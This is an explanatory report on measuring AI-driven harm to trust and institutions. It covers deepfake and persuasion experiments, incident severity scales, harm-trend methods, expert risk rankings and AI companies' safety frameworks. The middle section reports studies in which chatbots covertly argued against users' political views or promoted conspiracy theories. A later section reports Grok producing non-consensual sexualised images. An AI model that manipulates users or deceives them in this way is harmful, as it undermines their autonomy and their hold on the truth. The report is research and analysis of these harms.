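Readers who took the AI quiz became 0.31 standard deviations more worried about misinformation. Their trust in news outlets and social media platforms fell by 0.05 standard deviations on average. Campante and colleagues had reported a fall of 0.1 in an earlier version of the paper. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell from about 2.91 to 2.89 on a scale with a maximum of 3.

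Yet the same readers used the newspaper more. Among those whose browsing the researchers could track, daily visits rose by 2.5% compared with the other group over the next three days, then the increase faded. After five months, about 1.1 percentage points more of the AI quiz group still subscribed, meaning roughly a third fewer cancellations. Readers' stated willingness to pay for news did not change, so a survey alone would have missed the main effect.

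Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers want accurate signals about the world and value an outlet less when its signals are noisier. AI adds noise everywhere, but a careful outlet can filter some of it out. If AI adds Δ to a careless outlet's noise, it adds only αΔ to a careful one's, where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose a careful newspaper starts with a noise level of 1 and a careless social media feed with 4. If Δ is 3 and α is one third, the newspaper's noise rises to 2 and the feed's to 7. Readers are right to trust the newspaper a little less, but they have more reason to read it because its advantage over the feed has grown from 3 to 5.

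### Harm or adaptation

On this model, the fall in trust is mostly adaptation. Readers had overestimated how well they could recognise fakes, and learning this led them to rely on an outlet that checks its pictures. This is close to what O'Neill means by placing trust well. A small drop in trust in TikTok or a tabloid may be entirely deserved.

The drop in trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* is harder to judge. If its picture desk catches nearly every fake, readers trusted it less because of other people's deception. That is a harm, because the newspaper still deserved their trust. If fakes sometimes get through, readers were correcting an opinion that had been slightly too favourable. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because nobody measured how often the newspaper publishes fakes.

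Adapting also takes money or time, and the burden is uneven. A reader has to pay for a subscription or spend time checking, much as a judge has to spend longer checking citations. The extra visits came from people who already read the newspaper heavily, while light readers visited no more than before. The sample included few people who trust no outlet. The same lesson might lead them to give up on news altogether, which an experiment with a newspaper's subscribers would not detect.

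The effects on attitudes may not last. In February 2026, Campante and colleagues surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no effect on concern or trust. The sample was large enough to detect an increase in concern like the original one, so that result is fairly informative. The trust result is much less informative, since a fall of 0.05 standard deviations would have been too small to detect. One of the researchers works for the newspaper, which stands to gain from evidence that worried readers stay subscribed, although browsing and subscription records are less open to wishful interpretation than survey answers.

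### Repeated exposure and persuasion

Real deception rarely happens through a single clip or quiz, so experiments with repeated exposure are especially valuable. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups finished with a single openly persuasive conversation.

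Eight weeks of covert argument changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes/no question about the policy. The single open conversation changed them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because people outside a study don't have to sit through a chatbot's political argument.

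The eight-week study tested realistic exposure more than heavy exposure, since people who never raised the policy would have heard little about it. It also measured political opinions rather than trust, and someone can stop believing election results without changing any political opinion.

AI is very persuasive when researchers assign people to a conversation with it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Across nearly 20,000 conversations, the models moved people's views about 5 points further than the humans did. An earlier meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average, with large differences between models, topics and formats. Tadepalli, who summarises the 2026 study in the post *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), argues that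 there is still no evidence of comparable influence outside studies.

A rise in trust can also be a sign of successful deception. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The chatbots could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people whose chatbot promoted the conspiracy reported more trust in AI afterwards than people whose chatbot debunked it. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs, and telling the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy.

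*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI could make people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that they could make people more confident. This resembles the Obama experiment, where the deepfake caused doubt more easily than false belief. But lower confidence is not always harmful, because many people hold political views more firmly than their evidence justifies.

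The main experiments differ more in what they measured than in how large their effects were:

| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Main outcome | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccari and Chadwick | 2,005 | Deepfake with or without the reveal | No more false belief, but 8.5 points more uncertainty | Belief; trust in social media news |
| Schiff and colleagues | 15,287 | Politician's response to a real scandal | Support up by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations after text | Support for a politician; trust in the media |
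| Ternovski and colleagues | 3,321 | Warning about deepfakes | Suspicion of real videos up by 0.26 to 0.73 points out of seven | Belief about one video |
| Campante and colleagues | 17,199 | Quiz on AI pictures | Trust down by 0.05 standard deviations | Trust in named sources |
| Velez and colleagues | 3,160 | Covert argument over eight weeks | Opinion changed by 0.034 standard deviations | Opinion on a policy |

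None of these experiments measured trust in courts or elections. Schiff and colleagues came closest to measuring trust in an institution when they asked about "the media", and they generally found no effect. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and Britain whether AI messages from political campaigns are legitimate, a question closer to institutional harm. They describe penalties both for outreach that tries to persuade and for outreach that uses AI, so campaigns could lose standing with voters even when their messages are true.

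### Whether the fears are overstated

Many people expect far more harm than these experiments have found. In a survey of eight countries, 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study media and misinformation, cite the survey in their essay *Don't Panic Yet* and think the evidence does not justify this level of alarm.

*Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), which Simon and Altay wrote with Hugo Mercier, disputes three common fears about generative AI. The first is that AI will produce more misinformation. They reply that false stories were already plentiful, and that people's limited demand for them matters more than the supply. The second is that AI will make misinformation more convincing. They respond that a crude fake or a real photograph with a false caption is often convincing enough. The third is that AI will tailor lies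 to each person, and they point to the modest effects of earlier attempts at targeted persuasion. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay later add that humans, including politicians, deserve more of the worry than AI systems do.

The claim about persuasion is now weaker than the others, because AI can persuade people better than professional canvassers can. Simon accepts this in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), where he calls the models very good at persuasion but argues that turning this ability into real influence may be harder. The eight-week chatbot experiment supports him, since a persuasive system changes few minds if people seldom discuss politics with it.

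Some of the experiments on doubt also support him. Ternovski and colleagues showed people warnings, and Campante and colleagues gave them a quiz. Neither study used deceptive fakes from a real campaign. If hearing about fakes is enough to make people distrust real videos and good newspapers, exaggerated alarm could cause some of the damage that people fear from AI.

Even so, Simon and Altay's argument that misinformation rarely persuades people is mainly about whether AI changes what voters believe, and AI misuse can harm institutions without doing that. Invented precedents and machine-written letters take up the time of judges and legislators' staff whether or not they persuade anyone.

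Critics of the sceptical view also say that short experiments can't detect slow changes. Vaccari and Chadwick describe an "attitudinal spiral" in which fakes cause uncertainty, which leads to distrust and then to cynicism, and cynicism makes people careless about what they share. Their experiment lasted a few minutes and tested only the first two steps. It found that uncertainty had a very small effect on distrust.

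Whether small effects add up depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose each fake lowers trust by *e*, and a share *r* of that effect remains when the next fake arrives. After many fakes, the total loss approaches

total loss = *e* + *er* + *er*² + … = *e* ÷ (1 − *r*)

With the indirect effect of 0.015 points from the Obama experiment, the total is only 0.03 points if half of each effect remains when the next fake arrives. If 95% remains, the total is 0.3 points, which is a lot on a four-point scale. A one-off experiment measures *e* but not *r*. The formula also assumes that the tenth fake has as much effect as the first. People might get used to fakes, as Ternovski and colleagues suggest, or a run of them might convince someone that nothing can be trusted.

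A longer experiment would still miss changes that affect everyone at once. Suppose newspapers respond to fakes by refusing to publish any video they can't verify within a day. People in both groups then get slower news and see less genuine footage from war zones, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal the harm.

The reply that the harm is too slow to see is a strong criticism of the evidence, but it proves nothing by itself. It could excuse any failure to find harm, so anyone who relies on it should say what would count against it. For example, they might expect editors to spend more hours checking each video and courts to hear more challenges to genuine recordings. If neither happened over several years in which fakes were plentiful, the spiral would look unlikely.

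To test for effects that spread between people, researchers could randomise whole towns instead of individuals. They might inform 80% of people in some towns about deepfakes and 20% in others, then compare the people in each who were not informed. If those in the 80% towns had become more suspicious than those in the 20% towns, the suspicion must have spread through conversation or local news.

Such a study needs many more participants, because people in the same town resemble each other. The usual correction is

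effective sample = number of people ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

where *m* is the number of people surveyed per town and ρ measures how similar they are. With 50 towns, 200 people in each and a ρ of 0.02, the 10,000 people provide about as much information as 2,000 chosen independently.

Researchers could randomise protection against fakes, since no ethics committee would let them flood towns with fakes before an election. For instance, they could give local newspapers in half the towns a service that verifies pictures and videos a year before newspapers in the other half get it. They could then compare how many fakes the two groups published, how long editors spent checking, and how much readers trusted the newspapers.

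## Scoring severity and estimating trends

An experiment can show how much one fake or one warning changes people's attitudes. A regulator also has to compare that damage with deaths, thefts and power cuts, and find out whether it is getting worse. Researchers make the comparison using severity scales, which rate how bad a harm is on an ordered set of levels, each with a stated threshold.

### How the MIT tracker rates an incident

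The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies a severity scale to 1,600 AIID incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* explains that a language model rates each incident on 13 kinds of harm, at five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of these come from CSET's framework. The team later added psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and "epistemic harm" (broadly, damage to people's ability to know what is true).

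In Mylius's tool, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), a language model first summarises the news reports on an incident and lists the harms they mention. In a separate step, the model rates the severity of each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. This limits the influence of dramatic headlines, but any harm that the first step leaves out cannot be rated above negligible.

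MIT FutureTech, a research group, gives thresholds for the ten original categories. None of the categories is specifically about knowledge or truth. The closest is "toxic or malicious content", which covers misinformation.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Toxic or malicious content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations | At most moderately offensive content |
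| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns | Highly offensive content, or harmful misinformation affecting thousands |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression and undermining of democratic institutions | Targeted harassment, or incitement to violence affecting thousands |
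| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover | Large-scale coordinated attacks, or mass radicalisation |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Societal breakdown, or a global breakdown of truth and trust |

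The fake pre-election recording fits "election interference", so it would probably get level 2, the same as a broken leg or a $10,000 theft. It could stay at level 2 even if it decided the election. A rater who thought it had undermined democratic institutions could choose level 3, but the democratic norms column has no numerical threshold separating the two levels. The privacy thresholds, by contrast, depend on how many people a breach affects.

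The deposit case, with its two invented precedents, would be rated negligible in every category. The landlord's wasted afternoon cost less than $10,000, and nobody lost the case because of the fake precedents. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the deposit case would get the same rating for democratic norms as an incident in which a delivery robot scratched a car.

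The scale also doesn't measure the combined harm of thousands of such cases. The MIT AI Risk Initiative rates individual incidents and acknowledges that this "does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events". Its example is labour displacement, but the point also applies to courts. If each of the 2,184 decisions in Charlotin's database had cost the other side $3,000, each would be negligible, but the total would be about $6.6 million, which would be "substantial" if it came from a single event.

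### How consistent the ratings are

Mylius estimated from spot checks in 2025 that the tool's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. Differences were more common in categories that depend on wording rather than numbers, such as democratic norms. A one-point error matters there because it could reclassify election interference as the systematic undermining of institutions.

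The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more formal test, in which two reviewers independently rated ten incidents on the ten original kinds of harm, giving 100 pairs of ratings. The test measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa compares disagreement with the amount expected by chance, but this version gives more weight to larger disagreements.

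The weight of a disagreement is the square of the distance between the two ratings, so a disagreement between levels 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between levels 1 and 2. The reviewers' agreement scored 0.31 out of a possible 1, which by the usual convention is only "fair".

The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on final ratings. Several language models matched those final ratings at least as well as the reviewers had first matched each other. This supports using models as a cheaper alternative to human raters, but it doesn't show that the models' ratings are accurate, because the reviewers' initial agreement was so low. The test also did not cover epistemic harm.

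The severity levels are ordered but not evenly spaced, so averaging them can be misleading. If one pair of incidents is rated 1 and 5 for physical harm and another pair is rated 3 and 3, both pairs average 3, but the first involves more than a million deaths and the second fewer than 200.

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed 1,498 incidents from the tracker without assuming that the levels of harm were equally spaced. Each incident had 30 ratings, covering direct, indirect and inferred harm in each of ten categories. Harm to democracy ranked sixth for direct harm on a measure that rises as more incidents reach the upper levels, and fifth on another that rises as incidents cluster at the same level. Giudici and colleagues suggest that the categories ranked highest on the second measure may deserve closer attention when governments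 and companies set priorities.

That suggestion is doubtful, because the second list is almost exactly the first in reverse. Environmental harm tops the second list at 0.461, and a category in which every incident had the same rating would score 0.462. Nearly all incidents must therefore have the same rating for environmental harm, and its last place on the first list shows that this rating is "negligible". Democracy's score of 0.420 probably means that at least four in five of its ratings are negligible too. Giudici and colleagues do warn that a high bunching score doesn't by itself mean greater severity.

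Some of the ratings also appear to be wrong. Ten incidents had the top rating for direct financial loss, which the table defines as at least $100 billion. It is hard to believe that ten AI incidents have each cost that much.

### Whether the top levels are equally bad

The table puts global democratic collapse on the same level as a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion. Mylius says that each rating is relative to others in its category, and that he does not claim the levels are equivalent across categories. But people who use the ratings compare them across categories anyway. For example, the tracker's own MIT AI Risk Initiative timeline can sort incidents by their highest rating in any category, which makes sense only if a 4 for privacy is about as bad as a 4 for physical harm.

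The scale doesn't even equate deaths with money consistently. One death is equivalent to $1 million at the bottom of level 3, $10,000 at the top of level 4 (a million deaths or $10 billion), and $100,000 at the bottom of level 5. A loss of $50 billion fits no level, because level 4 ends at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion.

The democratic norms column is harder to compare because it has no units. Global democratic collapse would affect billions of people, possibly for generations, and would probably cause many deaths. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which used the rubric to have experts rank AI risks, raises this doubt too, suggesting that authoritarian lock-in, meaning a dictatorship that nobody can remove, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

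Saeri and colleagues also suspect that experts may have concentrated on the harms that were easiest to quantify, such as financial loss, and that two experts who gave the same rating may have imagined different disasters. They accept that small changes to the thresholds could move some risks above or below the 10% chance of catastrophe that they use as a reference level. They used the rubric because it was the best they could find and they needed a way to compare very different harms.

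That defence is reasonable. Anyone who divides a budget between election security and road safety is comparing the two, whether or not they write down how. A published rubric at least lets others object to particular thresholds. But *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), which calls such comparisons "implicit commensuration", points out that thresholds favour harms that are easy to count, such as casualties and property damage, over diffuse ones.

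Researchers could test how much the thresholds matter by giving half the raters a version of the scale in which level 5 for physical harm starts at 100 million deaths. If risks to democracy then changed rank, the ranking would depend partly on a threshold chosen for convenience.

### Scales from other fields

Some older scales score damage to institutions or public confidence directly. The US Cyber Incident Severity Schema, which the federal government adopted in 2016, has six levels, from 0 for inconsequential events to 5 for emergencies. It lists public confidence alongside national security, civil liberties and public health. A level 2 incident may affect one of these, and a level 3 incident is likely to have a demonstrable impact on one.

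Level 4 requires a significant impact and no longer lists public confidence. Level 5 requires an imminent threat to lives, to essential services on a wide scale or to the stability of the government. An attack that damaged only public confidence would therefore apparently score no higher than level 3, however bad the damage.

National risk assessments avoid one weakness of the MIT scale because experts rate scenarios rather than single recorded events. A scenario can describe a campaign that lasts for months, so experts can rate its accumulated effect. In the Dutch assessment, experts rate damage to the democratic system on the same five-step scale, from limited to catastrophic, that they use for other kinds of impact.

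The Swiss assessment includes loss of confidence in the state and its institutions, and converts its different kinds of damage into Swiss francs so that analysts can add them up. Critics can see the franc value given to lost confidence and argue for a different one, though assigning a value at all may seem crude. That is harder to do when two phrases only share a row in a table. In both countries the rating is a judgment about an imagined event, so it can help a government prepare but can't show what AI misuse has already done.

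Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations, took a different approach in his Breakout Scale of 2020. It has six categories based on how far an operation spreads, which outsiders can observe while it is still going on:

1. It stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without leaving its original community on any of them.
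3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media report it.
5. Celebrities or other very prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

The fake recording would be in category 4 once television news had covered it, and in category 6 if the authorities postponed the vote. Raters would probably agree on these categories more easily than on whether the recording had "undermined democratic institutions". However, the scale measures spread rather than belief. A news programme that debunked the recording could move it to category 4 even if every viewer accepted the correction. The scale is also little use for measuring harm to courts, because an invented precedent can mislead a judge without spreading.

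### Rating many small harms together

One way to deal with accumulation is to group related incidents before rating them. Gomez and colleagues tested this on ten cases, using the MIT categories and levels. Under their procedure, an incident normally had to reach level 4 and spread across borders to require international coordination.

In one of the ten cases, users prompted Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. At the peak it produced about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues thought a single image might deserve level 2 or 3 and millions together deserved level 4 or 5. But under the written thresholds, the images together reached only level 3, though in several categories. The scale has no rule for combining a 3 for privacy with a 3 for civil rights, so several substantial harms cannot produce a severe rating.

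Scoring a wave of invented precedents would raise the same problem. The wave might reach level 3 for financial loss and level 2 for civil rights, but the scale would not show that both harms came from the same weakness in how courts receive evidence of the law.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks and other financial firms must already add together related computer incidents with the same root cause. The rules also set thresholds, including more than 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses. A court service could write similar rules for invented citations, with thresholds for the number of cases, the hours judges lost and the number of courts affected. Unlike the AIID's variants, the incidents would not need to involve the same chatbot, because the shared cause could be lawyers filing citations without checking them.

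### Separating harm from exposure

Severity ratings don't show whether a problem is growing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of AIID incidents caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025. This could mean that misuse became more common, that more people used AI, or that journalists became more interested in deepfakes. The team advises treating such patterns as indicative.

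Mengesha and colleagues propose a method, adapted from epidemiology, for separating these explanations. The analyst begins with a question of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the harmful event and T the period. For courts, the question might be "Among filings that people draft with AI, how many contain an invented citation per year?"

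The analyst then estimates two quantities for each of two periods. Harm, *H*, is the number of harmful events, and exposure, *E*, is the number of occasions on which one could have occurred. The change in the harm rate is

change in rate = (*H*₂ ÷ *H*₁) ÷ (*E*₂ ÷ *E*₁)

Mengesha and colleagues sort the evidence for each estimate into four tiers:

1. An authoritative source measures the quantity directly.
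2. The analyst combines several partial sources, such as surveys and company statistics.
3. Experts suggest a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the experts can't agree or their range covers more than a factor of 100.

The weaker of the two estimates determines how much confidence the result deserves. If both trends are clear enough, they give one of four trajectories:

| | Harm rate rising | Harm rate falling |
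|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

The method can reverse the impression that a raw count gives. In Mengesha and colleagues' example of chatbots and self-harm, harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But conversations in which people sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. The trajectory was therefore "mitigating", even though the total harm grew.

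Comparing two periods also cancels out some errors. If a database records a tenth of all invented citations in both years, its count will double when the true number doubles. The errors don't cancel out if the detection rate changes, as it probably has for invented precedents.

### An illustration from the courts

Suppose lawyers and litigants draft 100,000 filings with AI in one year, and 1,000 of them contain an invented citation. The next year they draft 400,000, and 2,000 contain one. Harm has doubled and exposure has quadrupled, so the rate has halved (2 ÷ 4 = 0.5), from 1% to 0.5%. The trajectory is therefore "mitigating".

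That is encouraging for a lawyer deciding whether to use a chatbot, but the judges have twice as many bad filings to deal with. Mengesha and colleagues accept that total harm can be large and growing even when the trajectory is "mitigating", and they advise reading the trajectory alongside the underlying numbers.

The label also depends on the question. If total filings rose from 1 million to 1.1 million, the share of all filings with an invented citation rose from 0.10% to 0.18%, and the trajectory is "escalating". Both answers are correct, but the first describes how safely people use AI and the second describes the condition of the court. Anyone studying harm to institutions should normally ask the second question as well.

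Real estimates would be much less certain than these. Mengesha and colleagues let the analyst attach an uncertainty factor to each number. A factor of two means that the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. A computer draws many random values within these limits and counts how often each trajectory results. The method also shifts some weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is unclear. With a factor of two on all four numbers in the question about AI-assisted filings, the result would be about 57% mitigating, 33% unclassifiable and 10% escalating.

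So even if exposure quadrupled and harm doubled, there would be considerable doubt about whether the rate of harm had risen or fallen. Current data on courts are probably no better, because nobody counts AI-assisted filings.

### Why deliberate misuse is hard to classify

The method works best where somebody has to report both the harm and the activity that leads to it. American regulators require reports of crashes involving self-driving vehicles, and companies publish estimates of the miles they drive. Reported incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but miles driven rose faster, from roughly 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. The model gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

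Deliberate misuse leaves much poorer records, because attackers don't announce their attempts and their targets often don't report the failures. Mengesha and colleagues examined AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and found conflicting figures. Recorded data breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The total number of attacks was unknown, and they judged the trend unclassifiable.

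They reached the same result for deepfake investment scams. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but older research suggests that only about 5% of consumer fraud victims complain to an official body or a business watchdog. Nobody knows how many people saw a deepfake scam and ignored it.

An analyst can replace the unknown number of attempts with something easier to count, such as everyone who uses the internet. For election deception, this might be all registered voters. But that number hardly changes from year to year, so it doesn't indicate how many voters the deceivers tried to reach. The method also treats flat exposure inconsistently. Under the written definitions, a rising harm rate with flat exposure is "escalating". In the statistical version, the result is unclassifiable if exposure changes by less than about 5%, even if the number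 of deceived voters has increased tenfold.

Timing is also a problem for elections, because the method compares whole periods and would miss a burst of fake recordings that ended on polling day. Any difference between an election year and the year after would mainly reflect the end of the election.

Deception aimed at courts, journals and ministries can be easier to track, because all the material arrives in one place. A ministry knows how many comments its consultations received, though not how many people considered sending false ones. It can measure the harm as the number of comments each year that carry the name of someone who never sent them, and estimate that number by writing to a random sample of the people named, as described earlier.

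### Surveys of prevalence and limits of tolerance

Mengesha and colleagues conclude that incident reports are the wrong source for harms that are too diffuse, private or personal for people to report. They recommend measuring these harms with prevalence surveys, which estimate how common something is from a representative sample, and with data from the companies that run AI systems and platforms.

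A court service could survey its own files in this way. Each year it would draw filings at random, look up every citation and record the share of filings that cite at least one source that doesn't exist. To detect the rise from 0.10% to 0.18% in the earlier example, with the usual 80% power, it would need about 33,000 filings a year. Clerks couldn't check that many by hand, but software can compare citations with a legal database and leave only the unmatched ones for a person to check. Because the sample would include filings that nobody had complained about, the result would not depend on how suspicious judges or journalists were.

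A regular survey would also make it possible to respond to harms that never take the form of an incident. Gomez and colleagues call these "standing conditions", meaning continuous low-level harms with no clear beginning or end, such as the gradual erosion of reliable information. Because an alarm that goes off whenever such a harm exists would never stop, they propose copying banks, which expect some fraud and act when losses exceed a set tolerance.

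If 0.10% of filings had contained an invented citation each year for several years, a court service might investigate whenever the share passed 0.15%, and require lawyers to attach copies of the cases they cite if it passed 0.30%. The court service would need several years of data to set these thresholds, because if it set them during a bad year, it would be treating that year's level of harm as normal.

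## How measurement affects which AI risks come first

A government or company that can't address every AI risk at once has to rank them. There are figures for deaths and stolen money, but often none for damage to a court or an election, so where that damage ranks can depend on how someone fills in the missing number.

### How 272 experts rated AI risks

Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

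For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of the MIT severity scale, according to how bad they expected the harm to be over the next five years. For example, an expert who gave 5, 15, 30, 35 and 15 points to levels 1 to 5 put the mean severity at 3.4 and the chance of catastrophe, the top level, at 15%. Experts did this once assuming "business as usual" and once assuming that governments and organisations would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

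Of the 24 risks, the three about information are closest to the harms that AI misuse does to institutions. "False information" covers falsehoods that AI systems produce inadvertently, such as invented precedents. "Disinformation and influence" covers deliberate campaigns to manipulate politics, so it includes the fake pre-election recording. "Loss of consensus reality" is the risk that personalised falsehoods leave people without shared facts. The table compares these three risks with weapons and cyberattacks.

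| Risk | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigation | Experts who named it as a top-three concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 7% | At most 21.6% |
| Disinformation and influence | At most 3.44 | Over 5% | 5% to 10% | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | At most 3.44 | Over 5% | 5% to 10% | 21.6% |

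Saeri and colleagues tabulate severity scores only for the five highest-rated risks, so the limits in the last two rows follow from their other findings. The 7% for false information comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.

Weapons and false information are almost level on mean severity. Weapons are well ahead on the chance of catastrophe, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap (15.1% to 27.5% for weapons, 8.9% to 18.1% for false information). The two measures disagree because of the top level. Without it, the mean severity of each risk is

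weapons: (3.49 − 5 × 0.210) ÷ 0.790 = 3.1

false information: (3.44 − 5 × 0.128) ÷ 0.872 = 3.2

Experts expected false information to cause about as much harm as weapons, or slightly more, if no catastrophe happened. A government that mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes should put weapons first, but one that plans for bad but not catastrophic years has no clear reason to.

Different groups of experts also rated different risks. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 71 in false information, so comparing the ratings of these two risks partly means comparing two groups of people. All the experts, however, chose their three greatest concerns from the full list of 24 risks. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality were among the five most common choices but not among the five risks rated most severe, while the reverse was true of false information. Saeri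 and colleagues suggest that people may give more weight to well-known risks outside their own field, or may care about things that the severity scale doesn't fully capture. If the second explanation is right, the scale probably underrates loss of consensus reality.

### What mitigation changes

Experts expected pragmatic efforts to reduce every risk. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell by about 9 percentage points for weapons and about 6 for false information. These are proportional reductions of 43% and 45%, so mitigation hardly changes the relative size of the two risks.

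It does change which risks look urgent. Five risks stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. None of the information risks did. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. An official could reasonably prioritise those five, though the 10% line is somewhat arbitrary. False information would also have been above it if its chance of causing a catastrophe had fallen by a fifth instead of nearly half.

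The size of each fall is also hard to interpret. Experts may have thought some risks were easier to reduce, or the risks with the highest ratings may have had further to fall. The survey's definition of "pragmatic" efforts was deliberately vague, so one expert may have imagined labels on AI-generated videos while another imagined a new regulator.

### What the experts were counting

Saeri and colleagues warn that a disaster may be easier to picture from security risks than from gradual social change. They also suspect that easily quantified harms got more attention, and some of the experts' written comments support this.

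One expert justified a high rating for false information by citing scams, which they said cost around $10 billion a year in Australia alone. The expert compared the worldwide total with a threshold of $20 billion a year, which over five years adds up to the $100 billion that counts as catastrophic. This is a legitimate reading of the question, since experts had to rate all the harm over five years rather than a single incident. A diffuse harm can therefore reach the top level, which is almost impossible on the MIT tracker. But this works only for harms that can be added up in dollars, such as fraud losses, and not for many small losses of confidence in courts.

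The study has a separate category for fraud and scams. If many experts reasoned as this one did, the high rating for false information partly reflects stolen money that should be counted in that category, so the rating is weaker evidence of harm to institutions than it seems.

Experts who rated disinformation used different units. One cited deaths from disinformation operations in Russia's war with Ukraine, and so put only 0.1% on each of the two lowest levels. Another used the democratic norms column and judged the threat to fair elections overwhelmingly high. Both opinions are reasonable, but their average doesn't estimate any single kind of harm. It could understate harm to institutions, because some experts ignored harms they couldn't count, or overstate it, because others counted different kinds of harm.

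The study can't show how vulnerable courts seem to experts, either. Its questions covered 14 sectors of the economy, one of which combined courts with fire departments and the agencies that monitor water quality.

The percentages may be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record do. This affects the order of the risks less, unless specialists in some fields overestimate more than others.

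### Which risks AI companies track

AI companies have their own criteria for which risks to watch most closely, and these can exclude a harm before anyone rates it. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked capabilities that could cause severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI also had to be able to test for the capability. The harm had to be something people could not already cause without advanced AI, and it had to be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

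Damage to institutions scores low on these criteria. The fake recording injures nobody. Fake comments are not new, and one student sent millions of them to the FCC in 2017. The extra time judges spend checking citations builds up slowly, and courts can respond to it.

The same version removed persuasion from the tracked risks, although OpenAI had been rating its models on persuasion since 2023. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through rules against political manipulation and investigations of influence operations. Those measures may work well, but they apply to particular users after release and don't oblige OpenAI to hold back a model that is too persuasive.

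Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It set a critical level for models that could cause severe harm by systematically and substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. This brings elections within the framework, but it covers much less of the harm to courts and consultations, because a model can invent a precedent or write 10,000 letters without being unusually persuasive.

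Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, set formal thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for AI that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic dealt with societal harm separately, through usage rules that forbade election interference and a broader framework for thinking about harm, published in April 2025, that included effects on institutions. The framework set no level of damage at which Anthropic would have to act.

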